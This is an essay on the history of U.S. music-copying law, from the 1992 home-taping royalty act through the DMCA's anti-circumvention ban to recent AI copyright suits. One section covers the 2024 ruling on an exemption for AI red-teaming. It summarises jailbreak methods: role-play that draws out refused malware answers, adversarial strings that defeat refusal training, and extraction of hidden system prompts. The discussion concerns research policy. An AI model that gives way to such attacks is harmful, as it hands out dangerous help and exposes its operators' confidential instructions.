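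Nobody knew how much home taping cost the record industry. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992), a survey by Congress's technology office found that four in ten Americans aged ten or over taped recorded music in 1988. People who taped also bought more music than people who didn't, and the office could not tell how taping affected total sales. A Roper poll for songwriters and music publishers put lost sales at 322.5 million recordings a year. Hull (2002), in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, valued these at about $3.2 billion, more than three times the record industry's estimate.

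The law on home taping was also unsettled. In 1984 the Supreme Court had allowed people to record television programmes on Sony's Betamax machine to watch later. Electronics makers thought the ruling covered music as well, while music companies thought it applied only to television. Hull notes that the threat of a lawsuit kept DAT recorders out of most American shops until 1990.

### Failed bills and a lawsuit

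Senator Al Gore and Representative Henry Waxman introduced the first bills in early 1987, but neither passed. The bills would have required every digital recorder to contain a device that blocked copying. CBS Records proposed one called Copycode, which cut a narrow band of frequencies out of the music. A chip in the recorder would block recording when it detected the gap. The National Bureau of Standards tested Copycode at Congress's request and found that it sometimes blocked unencoded music. Some listeners could also hear the damage to the sound.

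Engineers then developed the Serial Copy Management System, which let people copy an original but not a copy. Record companies and electronics makers agreed on it in 1989, and in April 1990 Senator Dennis DeConcini of Arizona introduced a bill to require it in DAT recorders. The bill did not pass. Songwriters and music publishers opposed it because it gave them no money for home copies, and its supporters disagreed about whether it covered the digital compact cassette, a rival format that had just appeared.

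Sony started selling DAT recorders with the new copy control in the United States in June 1990. *The Audio Home Recording Act* (Kraut, 1992) describes the lawsuit and settlement that followed. On July 9, songwriters and publishers led by the lyricist Sammy Cahn sued Sony on behalf of 40,000 copyright owners, arguing that people would use the recorders overwhelmingly for infringement. A year later, the music and electronics industries announced a settlement. Electronics makers would install the copy control and pay royalties, music companies would stop fighting home taping in court, and both sides would ask Congress to make the terms law.

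Some companies had interests on both sides of this bargain. Sony bought CBS Records in 1988, Matsushita bought into MCA, and Philips owned PolyGram. By Hull's count, three of the six major record groups were part of companies that also sold recorders by 1990. A record company whose parent sells recorders has less reason to keep them off the market, which probably made a royalty easier to accept than another lawsuit.

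### The hearings

Seven of the nine witnesses at DeConcini's subcommittee hearing on October 29, 1991, supported the bill, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992). They included the pop singer Debbie Gibson, the chairman of Tandy (which owned the Radio Shack stores), the trade associations of the record companies, music publishers and electronics makers, and the National Consumers League. Ralph Oman, the federal register of copyrights, said the bill would not affect teenagers' ordinary cassettes, and that seventeen countries already compensated copyright owners for private copying.

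The other two witnesses opposed it. Philip Greenspun, a research assistant in electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that music, documents and spreadsheets were all coming to be stored as ones and zeros on the same tapes and discs. A royalty on blank music media would therefore become a tax on computer storage, and much of it would go to Sony and Matsushita, which competed with American computer makers. Greenspun and a colleague had already shown that a few common electronic parts could defeat the copy control, and he expected a ten-line computer program to do the same soon.

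Greenspun also described people the negotiators had overlooked. Amateur musicians copy a recording back and forth between machines to edit it, which the control would prevent unless they bought professional recorders. Blind people record letters and talking books, so they would pay royalties to record companies for storing their own voices. They also could not see the warning light when a machine refused to copy. Greenspun thought computers would make the bill look "laughably shortsighted". The second opponent, the journalist Frank Beacham, said that an estimated 73% of home taping did not involve commercial recordings.

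At a House subcommittee hearing on the bill in February 1992, Barry Manilow appeared for the performers. Tandy's chairman, John Roach, assured the members that the bill would cover every digital format likely to appear for the foreseeable future, and the songwriter George David Weiss joked that Congress would no longer have the industry coming back every year or two with a new problem. Three outside experts who testified were less confident. The House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1993) contains both remarks and the experts' testimony.

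Jessica Litman, a copyright scholar at Wayne State University, neither supported nor opposed the bill. She pointed out that it covered all digital formats, present and future, but required each to contain a copy control designed for 1991 equipment. Litman recommended an expiry date for the copy control requirement, so that Congress would have to check how it had worked. The engineer Irwin Lebow supported the bill's aims but warned that its loose definitions could cover ordinary computers, since digital machines store a symphony and an airline schedule in the same way. Wayne Green, a magazine publisher who spoke for small record labels, opposed the bill. In a survey of his readers, only about 1.5% had exchanged tapes with other people.

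The computer industry's complaints changed the bill. Its trade association wrote to the Senate committee in November 1991 that the definition of a recording was too broad, and the committee consulted the industry and wrote a narrower one. Congress also changed some details that Litman had criticised. Featured performers gained the right to claim royalties themselves, and music companies lost the power to replace the official distribution procedure by a two-thirds vote. The copy control still had no expiry date when the bill became law on October 28, 1992.

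### What the act did

The copy control works by attaching a hidden two-digit code to each recording. On a DAT cassette, 11 marks a copyrighted original, 10 marks a copy, and 00 means that nobody has claimed copyright through the system. A recorder that detects 11 makes the copy and marks it 10. If it detects 10, it does not record. The owner of an album can make any number of digital copies from the original, but nobody can make digital copies of those copies.

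Analogue sources, such as vinyl records, carry no code, so the recorder treats the first digital copy of one as an original. This left a way around the control, as Green had explained to the House. Someone could play a blocked digital copy through an analogue cable and record it again. The new tape would start with a clean code, and Green said nobody would hear the difference.

The *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (U.S. Congress, 1992) sets the royalty on a digital recorder at 2% of the manufacturer's or importer's price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8 ($12 for a machine with two recorders). The royalty on blank media is 3%. The royalty is therefore $6 on a $300 recorder and 30 cents on a $10 pack of blank discs. The Copyright Office collects the money and deducts its costs, and the act divides the rest as follows.

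| Recipient | Share of royalties |
|---|---|
| Record companies | 38.4% |
| Featured performers | 25.6% |
| Songwriters | 16.7% |
| Music publishers | 16.7% |
| Session musicians | 1.75% |
| Backing singers | 0.9% |

In return, the act bars copyright suits against the makers of digital and analogue recorders, and against consumers who use them to copy music for noncommercial purposes. Congress barred these suits without declaring home taping lawful. Hull thinks this distinction is significant because other exemptions in copyright law specify that the use is not an infringement.

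Each of these benefits depended on the definition of a "digital audio recording device". The device's recording function must be designed or marketed mainly for copying music for private use, which excludes general-purpose computers. The object it copies from must contain only sounds and whatever is needed to play them, which excludes any disk that also holds unrelated software. The act also excludes professional recorders, dictation machines and answering machines.

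The act is hard to classify as strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which means the public would be better off without the rule. Consumers gained legal protection, and manufacturers could sell the machines without fear of being sued. But people who taped their own music paid royalties to an industry they had not harmed, and Congress never had a reliable estimate of the harm the royalties were meant to compensate for.

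### Few buyers, then the Rio

Neither DAT nor its successors, the digital compact cassette and Sony's MiniDisc, became popular with American consumers. Hull's figures up to 2000 show that the bargain produced little in royalties. The 2001 figure comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses*, and the last two come from the Office's *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets*.

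| Year | Royalties received |
|---|---|
| 1992 (last quarter) | $118,227 |
| 1993 | $517,581 |
| 1994 | $520,505 |
| 1995 | $468,890 |
| 1996 | $370,993 |
| 1997 | $878,358 |
| 1998 | $1,449,806 |
| 1999 | $3,408,610 |
| 2000 | $5,425,765 |
| 2001 | $3,703,470 |
| Fiscal 2021 | None |
| Fiscal 2022 | About $4,000 |

Receipts through the end of 2000 totaled about $13 million, little more than 1% of what the record industry said it lost to taping in a single year. Administration took roughly a quarter of the money in the early years. If the 40,000 songwriters and publishers in the Sony suit had split their third of the 1993 royalties equally, each would have received about $3.20. Greenspun had told the Senate that a popular polka composer could expect $1.37. The groups that shared the songwriters' and publishers' fund could not agree on how to divide the 1995 to 1998 royalties and did not receive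 them until 2001.

Royalty receipts rose in the late 1990s as music CD recorders and blank music discs reached ordinary shops. Hull concluded in 2002 that the act was reviving and should have higher rates. That turned out to be wrong, because people increasingly copied music on computers and onto blank data discs, and the act required no royalties on either.

The record companies had tried to close this gap in 1998 by suing Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music in MP3, a format that reduces a music file to about a twelfth of its original size. Owners copied songs to it from a computer by cable. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked a court to stop sales because the Rio had no serial copy control and Diamond paid no royalties.

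The companies lost at the trial court and again on appeal. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) held that the act covered the Rio only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which was not a digital musical recording because it holds word processors and other programs as well as songs. The Rio also could not record from a broadcast. The computer was outside the act because its main purpose was not recording music.

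The trial judge had worried that this reading would destroy the act, since any recorder could avoid regulation if its music first passed through a computer. O’Scannlain replied that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. Diamond had submitted a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, who said that the computer industry would have fought the bill without the exclusion. The copy control would have been pointless anyway. MP3 files carried no copyright codes, and the act's technical rules required recorders to treat unlabelled music as an original. The Rio could not pass songs to another device, so it already allowed less copying than the control would have.

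Later courts followed the same reasoning. The Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, which grew out of the RIAA to collect the royalties, sued Ford, General Motors and their suppliers in 2014 over car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the alliance in 2020 because those drives also contained software. The case is a small example of policy feedback, but the alliance could not overcome the definitions its founders had accepted in 1991.

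### Litman's theory of copyright lawmaking

Litman's *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (1989), which the House subcommittee reprinted with her testimony, explains that copyright laws age badly because of how Congress writes them. Since the early twentieth century, Congress has usually asked the affected industries to negotiate a bill and then enacted what they agreed on. The resulting law resembles a contract among the negotiators, giving copyright owners broad rights and each group of users a narrow exception for whatever it is doing at the time.

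An industry that does not yet exist cannot negotiate an exception, so when it appears, the broad rights apply to it and none of the exceptions fits. The copyright act of 1909 exempted coin-operated music machines, then a minor novelty. Jukebox owners later built a business on that exception and defended it until Congress revised the law in 1976. Radio stations did not exist in 1909 and had no exception, and by the 1920s songwriters were demanding payment from them.

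The tape act fits this account of the process well. Private parties wrote the bill, and Litman told the subcommittee that no member of Congress had drafted it. It specified the electronics of 1991 in detail and was vague wherever the parties still disagreed. She said the parties had used three federal agencies to enforce their deal while giving those agencies little power to question whether it served the public. She also predicted that the bill would have unintended effects on new products by 1994, and the Rio confirmed her general point a few years after that date.

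The theory is less accurate about who would lose. Litman expected the makers and users of future products to lose, yet the makers of MP3 players benefited from a bargain they had no part in. Computer companies had obtained an exception to protect their own machines, and it also covered anything that copied from a computer. An established industry's exception can therefore help newcomers whose products depend on that industry's.

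The users fared worse, because their computers were outside the act's protection as well as its royalties. In 2000 a federal trial court rejected the file-sharing service Napster's argument that its users were only moving their own music around, as Rio owners did. Hull quotes that court's view that the Rio case had involved "an inapplicable statute". The appeals court that had decided the Rio case agreed the next year. From 2003 to 2008 the record companies took legal action against some 35,000 people accused of sharing music online. Their copying fell under the broad right and outside the narrow exception, as Litman's theory would predict.

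### The satellite exception

Another music bargain from the same decade protected established firms for much longer. American radio stations pay songwriters and publishers for the music they play, but have never had to pay record companies or performers. In 1995 Congress gave the owners of recordings a right to payment for digital performances but exempted ordinary broadcasters. The Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2018) explains that Congress set different rules for digital services it thought resembled radio and those it thought resembled physical records.

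Subscription services that sent music to homes by cable or satellite received a licence to play any recording, at a rate that officials would set if the parties could not agree. The officials had to balance four aims that Congress wrote in 1976 for other music royalties. One was to "minimize any disruptive impact on the structure of the industries involved". This was an unusually direct instruction to protect existing businesses, both the record companies and the services that paid them.

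Internet radio had appeared by 1998, and Congress extended the same licence to it but set royalties by a different test. Webcasters would pay what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed in an open market, with no adjustment for disruption. Services that existed on July 31, 1998, kept the older, gentler standard. Congress included two satellite radio companies in this group because they already held federal broadcasting licences, although neither had any listeners yet. XM began broadcasting in 2001 and Sirius in 2002, and the two merged in 2008.

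The difference was worth a lot of money. For 2007 to 2012, the federal copyright royalty judges decided that a reasonable rate for satellite radio could be as high as 13% of revenue, but they set rates that rose from 6% to 8%, largely because a higher charge might have disrupted companies that were not yet profitable. By the end of that period, each percentage point was worth roughly $30 million a year. Meanwhile, the internet service Pandora was spending about half its revenue on royalties. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the legal standard, because Pandora paid per song played and earned little from advertising, while satellite listeners paid a monthly subscription.

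The Music Modernization Act of 2018 ended the separate standard after twenty years and applied the willing-buyer test to everyone. But Congress kept satellite radio's existing rate, which the judges had just raised to 15.5%, until the end of 2027. Sirius XM, which had opposed parts of the bill, will by then have had almost thirty years of rates that began with a licence from the 1990s. Ordinary radio stations kept their complete exemption.

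The satellite terms probably lasted longer than the tape royalty because Congress attached them to particular companies, which survived and kept their lobbyists. It attached the tape royalty to a kind of machine, and customers could avoid it by buying another kind. Congress never had to repeal the tape act as it had repealed the margarine tax. The royalty is still law, but it brought in only thousands of dollars in fiscal 2022.

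The act's copy control rules had more influence than its royalties. Congress required manufacturers to build a copy control into their recorders and banned devices and services whose "primary purpose or effect" was to get around it. In 1997 the RIAA used that ban to win a temporary injunction against Technolab, which sold a box for copying from one DAT recorder to another. Litman had told the House in 1992 that the United States seemed to be the first country to require such a control, and that other copyright owners would want their own version. In 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act extended the ban on circumvention from music recorders to digital locks on all kinds of copyrighted works.

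## The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and its reach into AI

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) borrowed the tape law's idea and much of its wording. The 1992 law banned devices meant to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or otherwise circumvent" the copy control. In September 1995 a Clinton administration working group proposed a similar ban for every kind of copyrighted work. It listed the same verbs in the same order and cited the tape law as a precedent. The first four verbs appear unchanged in the 1998 statute, which is good evidence of copying. In 2024 the Copyright Office had to decide whether a researcher who prompts a chatbot to break its safety rules has bypassed or deactivated anything.

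### The bargain

Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents and trademarks, chaired the working group. In its report, usually called the White Paper, the group also argued that a company carrying its customers' files over the internet should be liable for their infringements even if it knew nothing about them. Telephone companies, online services, libraries and electronics makers opposed the bills that followed, which died in 1996.

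Lehman had meanwhile taken the proposals to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers copyright treaties. A draft treaty included a ban on circumvention devices much like the one in the American proposals. Many delegations disliked the ban, and the two treaties they adopted in December 1996 required only "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention. A country could have met that requirement by punishing people who break a lock in order to infringe. The administration nevertheless sent Congress a bill that also banned the tools, presenting a proposal that had failed at home as a way to fulfil an international commitment.

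Film studios, record companies and publishers wanted the bill, but the telephone companies would not accept it without protection from lawsuits over their customers' conduct. In the spring of 1998 the two sides agreed that copyright owners would get the rule on locks and internet providers would get a shield from damages if they removed infringing material on request. The Senate passed the package 99 to 0 in May, and President Clinton signed the act on October 28. Like the tape act, it was the kind of negotiated law Litman had described.

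The House Commerce Committee worried that the ban on breaking digital locks would "inexorably create a pay-per-use society". Congress responded by adding a regular review of the ban. At each review, the Copyright Office must consult NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. NTIA (2024) quoted the committee's warning in its advice to the Office 26 years later. The agency became the ban's most persistent critic inside the government, although the White Paper that proposed the ban came from the same department.

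### Locks, takedowns and subpoenas

Section 1201 of the copyright law distinguishes two kinds of digital lock. An access lock, such as the encryption on a DVD, keeps people from reading, watching or running a work at all. A copy lock lets them use the work but not duplicate it.

| | Breaking the lock | Supplying tools to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access lock | Banned, unless an exemption applies | Banned |
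| Copy lock | Not banned | Banned |

Congress did not ban the act of breaking a copy lock, because copying is sometimes lawful as fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. In practice, though, few people can break a copy lock without a tool that somebody else made. A tool is illegal if any one of three conditions holds: its makers "primarily designed" it for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or its makers market it for circumvention.

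Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some kinds of work from the ban on breaking access locks, on the advice of the register of copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants have to show that the ban is stopping lawful uses, or probably will in the next three years. The first review, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In the ninth, the register recommended more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). These include exemptions for film clips used in teaching, tractor repairs, and good-faith security research.

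An exemption permits breaking a digital lock but not supplying the tool to break it. A blind reader may lawfully unlock an e-book so that software can read it aloud, but a company that sold a program for unlocking it could still be sued. NTIA warned that this could make exemptions worthless in practice, since most people who hold one need someone else's help to use it.

Section 512 contains the internet providers' half of the bargain. Under its notice-and-takedown system, a website that stores users' files avoids damages if it names an agent to receive complaints, removes material promptly after one arrives, and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. If the user objects, the site restores the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant has sued. Most sites have good reason to remove first, because wrongly keeping a video may end their protection from damages, while wrongly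 removing it loses them only that video.

Under section 512(h), a copyright owner can also ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering a provider to identify a customer accused of infringement. The owner must file a sworn statement but does not need to sue or get a judge's approval. Record companies obtained more than 2,000 of these subpoenas in 2003 for their campaign against file sharing. Verizon resisted, and that December a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not apply to companies that merely carry data. The record companies then had to sue unnamed defendants to learn their identities.

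### The letter to Edward Felten

The rule on locks affected computer scientists almost immediately. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of some 200 music, electronics and technology companies, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could defeat its new protections for digital music. Four of the six protections were watermarks, faint signals hidden in the sound for a player to detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, worked on the challenge with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, and after three weeks they believed they had defeated all four watermarks. Accepting the prize would have required them to keep their methods secret, so they gave it up and wrote a paper for a workshop in Pittsburgh.

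On April 9, 2001, Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the RIAA who also acted for the consortium, wrote to Felten that publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. He sent copies to Princeton's general counsel and the workshop's organisers. Felten withdrew the paper on the day the team was due to present it.

In June the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued on the team's behalf, seeking a ruling that publication was lawful. The RIAA answered that it had never intended to sue. The team presented the paper at a security conference in August, and in November a federal judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a dispute. Felten did not appeal, citing assurances from the industry and the Justice Department that the act did not threaten such research.

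The paper therefore appeared about four months late, and no court ruled on whether the threat had any legal basis. That August the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a flaw in Intel's encryption for digital video but would not publish it, for fear of prosecution or a lawsuit in the United States. Nobody can count the papers that researchers never wrote, so the size of this deterrent effect is unknown.

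### Why section 1201 has proved hard to narrow

The WIPO treaties would have allowed Congress to ban only circumvention that leads to infringement, so a narrower rule was possible in 1998. Representative Rick Boucher of Virginia introduced a bill with a similar limit in 2002, with support from libraries and electronics companies. It had a hearing in 2004 but never reached a vote. Film studios and record companies lobbied against it, and their opposition may be enough to explain why it failed.

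Phone unlocking is a better test because the public was angry and the opposition was weak. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress ended the exemption that let people unlock newly bought phones to use them on another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress passed a law that restored the exemption but left the ban and the three-yearly review intact. Legislators who agreed that the rule had produced a bad result still found it easier to add an exception than to reopen the 1998 bargain, a pattern Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

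Trade agreements have made the ban on circumvention even harder to change. Since the early 2000s the United States has written versions of section 1201 into its agreements with Singapore, Australia, South Korea and others, including the 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada. These commitments also bind the United States, so Congress could put the country in breach by narrowing the ban too far. Each new agreement made the original choice harder to abandon, as each new adopter does in Arthur's model. The case for lock-in is therefore stronger for the ban than for any other provision of the act.

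### A petition about chatbots

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to let researchers break access locks on generative AI models to look for bias. Weiss proposed no wording and did not appear at the hearing, but better-organised supporters took up the request. They included HackerOne, which arranges rewards for people who report security flaws, the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics. These supporters widened the purpose from bias to "trustworthiness", which also covers sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful output. An existing exemption already protected security research, but they feared it would not protect someone testing whether a chatbot discriminates by race. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia sent letters on the value of the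 research.

The exemption's opponents were an app makers' trade group, a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II, and the two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. No AI developer objected in its own name. The disc licensors pointed out that the exemption might apply to any disc player or television with some AI in it. Their licences would be worth much less without section 1201, which explains why they opposed a petition about chatbots. Joint Creators II called the request a "back-door mechanism to create new law" while legislators and agencies were still working on AI.

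Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. She accepted that the research was valuable and that fair use would probably protect it. She limited her analysis to chatbots and image generators that run on a company's own servers, because supporters had given no example of section 1201 obstructing work on models that people run themselves. Supporters had named three obstacles, but an exemption could help only if section 1201's ban on breaking locks was what stood in the researchers' way, and Perlmutter concluded that it was not.

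The first was the user account. A company can ban a researcher who violates its terms of service, and the researcher might then open another account. Perlmutter agreed that a password system is a typical access lock and that hacking one could break the law. But a person who signs in with a valid password opens the lock in the normal way, and most trial courts have held that doing so without permission is not circumvention.

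Supporters also complained of rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers get around them by spacing out their requests or switching internet addresses. Section 1201 protects a measure only if people need to apply something, such as a key, to gain access, and a rate limit only requires them to wait. OpenAI's documentation explained how to space out requests, so Perlmutter regarded doing so as closer to compliance than to circumvention.

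Safeguards on a model's output were a harder question. Some companies filter questions and answers, some add hidden instructions called a system prompt, and most train the model to refuse certain requests. Researchers try to get past these measures with jailbreak prompts. One study in the record described a chatbot that refused a question about malware, then answered it as part of a role-play. In another, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content without any attack. Perlmutter reasoned that the safeguards do not control access to anything, because the system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other and an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts gets through. She thought the nearest thing to traditional lock-breaking was a string of seemingly random characters that defeats a model's training to refuse, but she doubted that even this would count.

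She also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. Researchers had left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of their main jailbreaking experiment partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The image generator Midjourney had banned an author of an article on its near-copies of copyrighted pictures, then banned two replacement accounts without refunds, but the project was finished anyway. Neither company had invoked the act. Some of the academics had themselves written that legal protection would not stop companies from closing accounts. The record contained nothing like Oppenheim's letter to Felten. Perlmutter did not require such a letter, but she gave its absence weight because she doubted that a lawsuit could succeed.

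That standard is hard to meet for a claim about deterrence. Felten's case left evidence because the team had already written the paper when the letter arrived, but a researcher who consults a lawyer and drops the idea leaves none. Still, the supporters had more than a year to collect examples of deterrence, and they submitted none that she could trace to section 1201.

### NTIA's dissent, and a refusal that supporters welcomed

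NTIA backed an exemption modelled on the one for security research. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. NTIA argued that a researcher circumvents a lock if their prompt gets a chatbot to reveal the system prompt it was trained to keep secret. The argument is stronger here than on the malware question, because a system prompt is text that the company wrote and hid, and it may well be copyrighted. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to be circumvention.

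NTIA also asked the Office to state plainly which techniques fall outside the act, because uncertainty burdened research. As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the security exemption to cover some of this work. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption through the normal process. She was reluctant to exempt research on other companies' servers without their permission, since each request uses the company's computing power. She also feared that exempting harmless techniques would imply that people who used them without an exemption were breaking the law.

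The Librarian adopted the recommendation. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office lawyer quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said that the subject fell outside section 1201 and that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law told AI researchers that they had "cause to celebrate" in an article co-written by Harley Geiger, who had testified for the Hacking Policy Council. The Office had now stated in writing that jailbreak prompts, replacement accounts and ways around rate limits do not by themselves violate section 1201, and a researcher who receives a threat can cite that statement. The supporters' reading of the decision is accurate, although they had an obvious reason to present a defeat as a victory and the council's own filings had described these techniques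 as ways around technological barriers. On these points, a clear statement may be more useful than an exemption, which would have expired after three years.

The register's opinion is still less than a safe harbour, because it does not bind courts and covers only the techniques in the record. According to the article, someone who breaks encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably still violates section 1201. Researchers can also face claims under the federal computer crime law or for breach of contract.

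Officials applied general definitions from 1998 to a new technology, and most of what AI researchers do fell outside them, so the outcome does not show lock-in. The act did influence where the argument took place. The researchers' main problem was that companies could close their accounts, which has little to do with copyright. They brought it to the Copyright Office because the 1998 act had created a regular proceeding in which outsiders could ask for permission to study protected software, and no comparable proceeding existed for AI. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act instead.

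### The next review

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every existing exemption for which it had a petition, except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, including the disputed medical one. Because an AI research exemption was refused in 2024, there is none to renew, and one could come only through a new class. The Office's announcement mentions repair but not the subjects of the other classes, so it is unclear whether AI research is among them. Supporters of each class have until December 7, 2026, to file their evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

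Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the objections to the medical exemption came from Philips and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, weeks after a court had upheld it. Record companies and studios wanted the law to fight piracy, but it now also has defenders outside those industries, who want to keep it because they use it to control repairs.

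In June 2026, the House also passed a bill by voice vote that would change who runs the process. According to *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), the bill would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the register, and have the president appoint the register with the Senate's consent. Mullin writes for EFF, which urged the Senate to reject the bill, arguing that it would make the Office more political.

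### What AI lawsuits have done with the act

American copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in November 2026 (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*). Music publishers had brought most of the new cases in August (Kim, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*). The central dispute in most such cases is whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, but the DMCA gives plaintiffs a way to claim damages that may not depend on the answer.

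One such claim uses section 1202, which prohibits removing "copyright management information" such as an author's name or licence terms. Damages start at $2,500 for each violation, so a publisher that proved 10,000 violations would receive at least $25 million. Bersh (2026) explains in *Beyond Infringement* that Congress meant the provision to keep internet users aware of the terms attached to a work.

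Programmers who had posted code on GitHub used section 1202 to sue GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They argued that coding tools trained on their work produced similar code without their names and licences. EFF (2025) pointed out that they did not claim the new code infringed their copyright. The trial judge dismissed the section 1202 claim but let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case ended. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described this as one of the first such appeals about AI. Many courts had applied section 1202 only when someone strips such information from an existing work, and the programmers wanted the section to cover new works that lack the information as well.

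On September 16, 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the programmers' claim. Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026) notes that the court agreed with a brief from EFF, which argued that the act created no new right to be credited. Section 1202 claims have had little more success elsewhere. In 2025 a judge rejected authors' claim that Meta had stripped copyright notices from books to hide infringement, because he had already found that the training was fair use and so there was no infringement to hide.

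Claims under section 1201 depend on how AI developers obtained their data. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag, argued that OpenAI had circumvented the publisher's robots.txt file, which websites use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of the site. A federal judge dismissed that claim in December 2025 because a request to keep out does not control access. The ruling matches Perlmutter's reasoning about rate limits.

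The record companies have a stronger claim. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno, whose software generates songs, for training on their recordings. In September 2025 they also accused Suno of breaking YouTube's encryption to copy the recordings by "stream ripping", which means saving a stream as a file. They asked for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Some courts have held that breaking an access lock is illegal even if the copying that follows is lawful, so this claim could survive a finding that training is fair use.

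Suno argues that YouTube's encryption controls copying rather than access, because anyone can watch without paying, and that section 1201 does not prohibit breaking copy controls. This defence depends on a distinction that Congress drew in 1998 to protect fair use by ordinary people. Warner, one of the companies that had complained of theft, settled in November 2025 and agreed to license its music to Suno.

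Technology companies use the ban too. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells data from Google's search results, and accused it of circumventing a system that blocks automated copying. Google is also a defendant in lawsuits over AI training. It has little interest in the record industry's original purpose, but it now has a reason to want section 1201 to stay broad.

Section 512, by contrast, has lost some of its force. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox in a case that record companies brought over its customers' piracy. The Court held that a provider is not liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it intended to contribute (Help Net Security, *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*, 2026). GitHub, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all supported that standard. The ruling did not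 change the text of section 512, but it reduced the liability that the section protects providers from, so they now have less to lose by ignoring its conditions. Copyright owners who relied on the 1998 bargain have a new reason to ask Congress to change it.

### A subpoena for training data

Copyright owners who suspect that a developer trained on their work often cannot prove it, because developers rarely publish lists of their training data. The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, which Senator Peter Welch of Vermont first introduced in 2024, would let them find out without suing. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) includes it among the bills available to the Congress that meets in January 2027.

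The bill's procedure resembles the one in section 512(h). A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work would ask the clerk of a federal district court for a subpoena and sign a sworn declaration of the subpoena's purpose. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records that identify it. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Welch's office has compared the process to the one used for internet piracy. The RIAA, songwriters' groups and the actors' union support the bill.

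A section 512(h) subpoena requires a company to identify someone else, whereas a TRAIN Act subpoena would require a developer to produce evidence against itself. Defendants normally have to produce such evidence only after a plaintiff has filed a plausible lawsuit. Developers are likely to object that any copyright owner who suspects their work was used could demand their records, and that a list of training data is a trade secret.

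The bill shows that drafters still turn to the 1998 act for tools, but not that the act has limited their choices. Congress could just as easily require every developer to publish a summary of its training data, as California has done since January 2026. Subpoenas suit record companies and publishers, which have lawyers and large catalogues, better than they suit a photographer, who would have to send a separate request to each developer. The federal NO FAKES bill on voice cloning borrows the act's other main tool, the duty to take material down after a complaint.

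## Voice cloning, from Tennessee's ELVIS Act to the federal NO FAKES bill

In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Universal Music, which releases both singers' records, got streaming services to remove it, but had little basis for a copyright claim. Copyright protects a particular recording, and the federal statute lets anyone make a new recording that imitates it. On YouTube, Universal reportedly relied on a producer's spoken tag, a snippet of an existing recording that Ghostwriter had left in the song. Without the tag, Universal would have had no copied recording to cite.

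### A Nashville law, passed in 71 days

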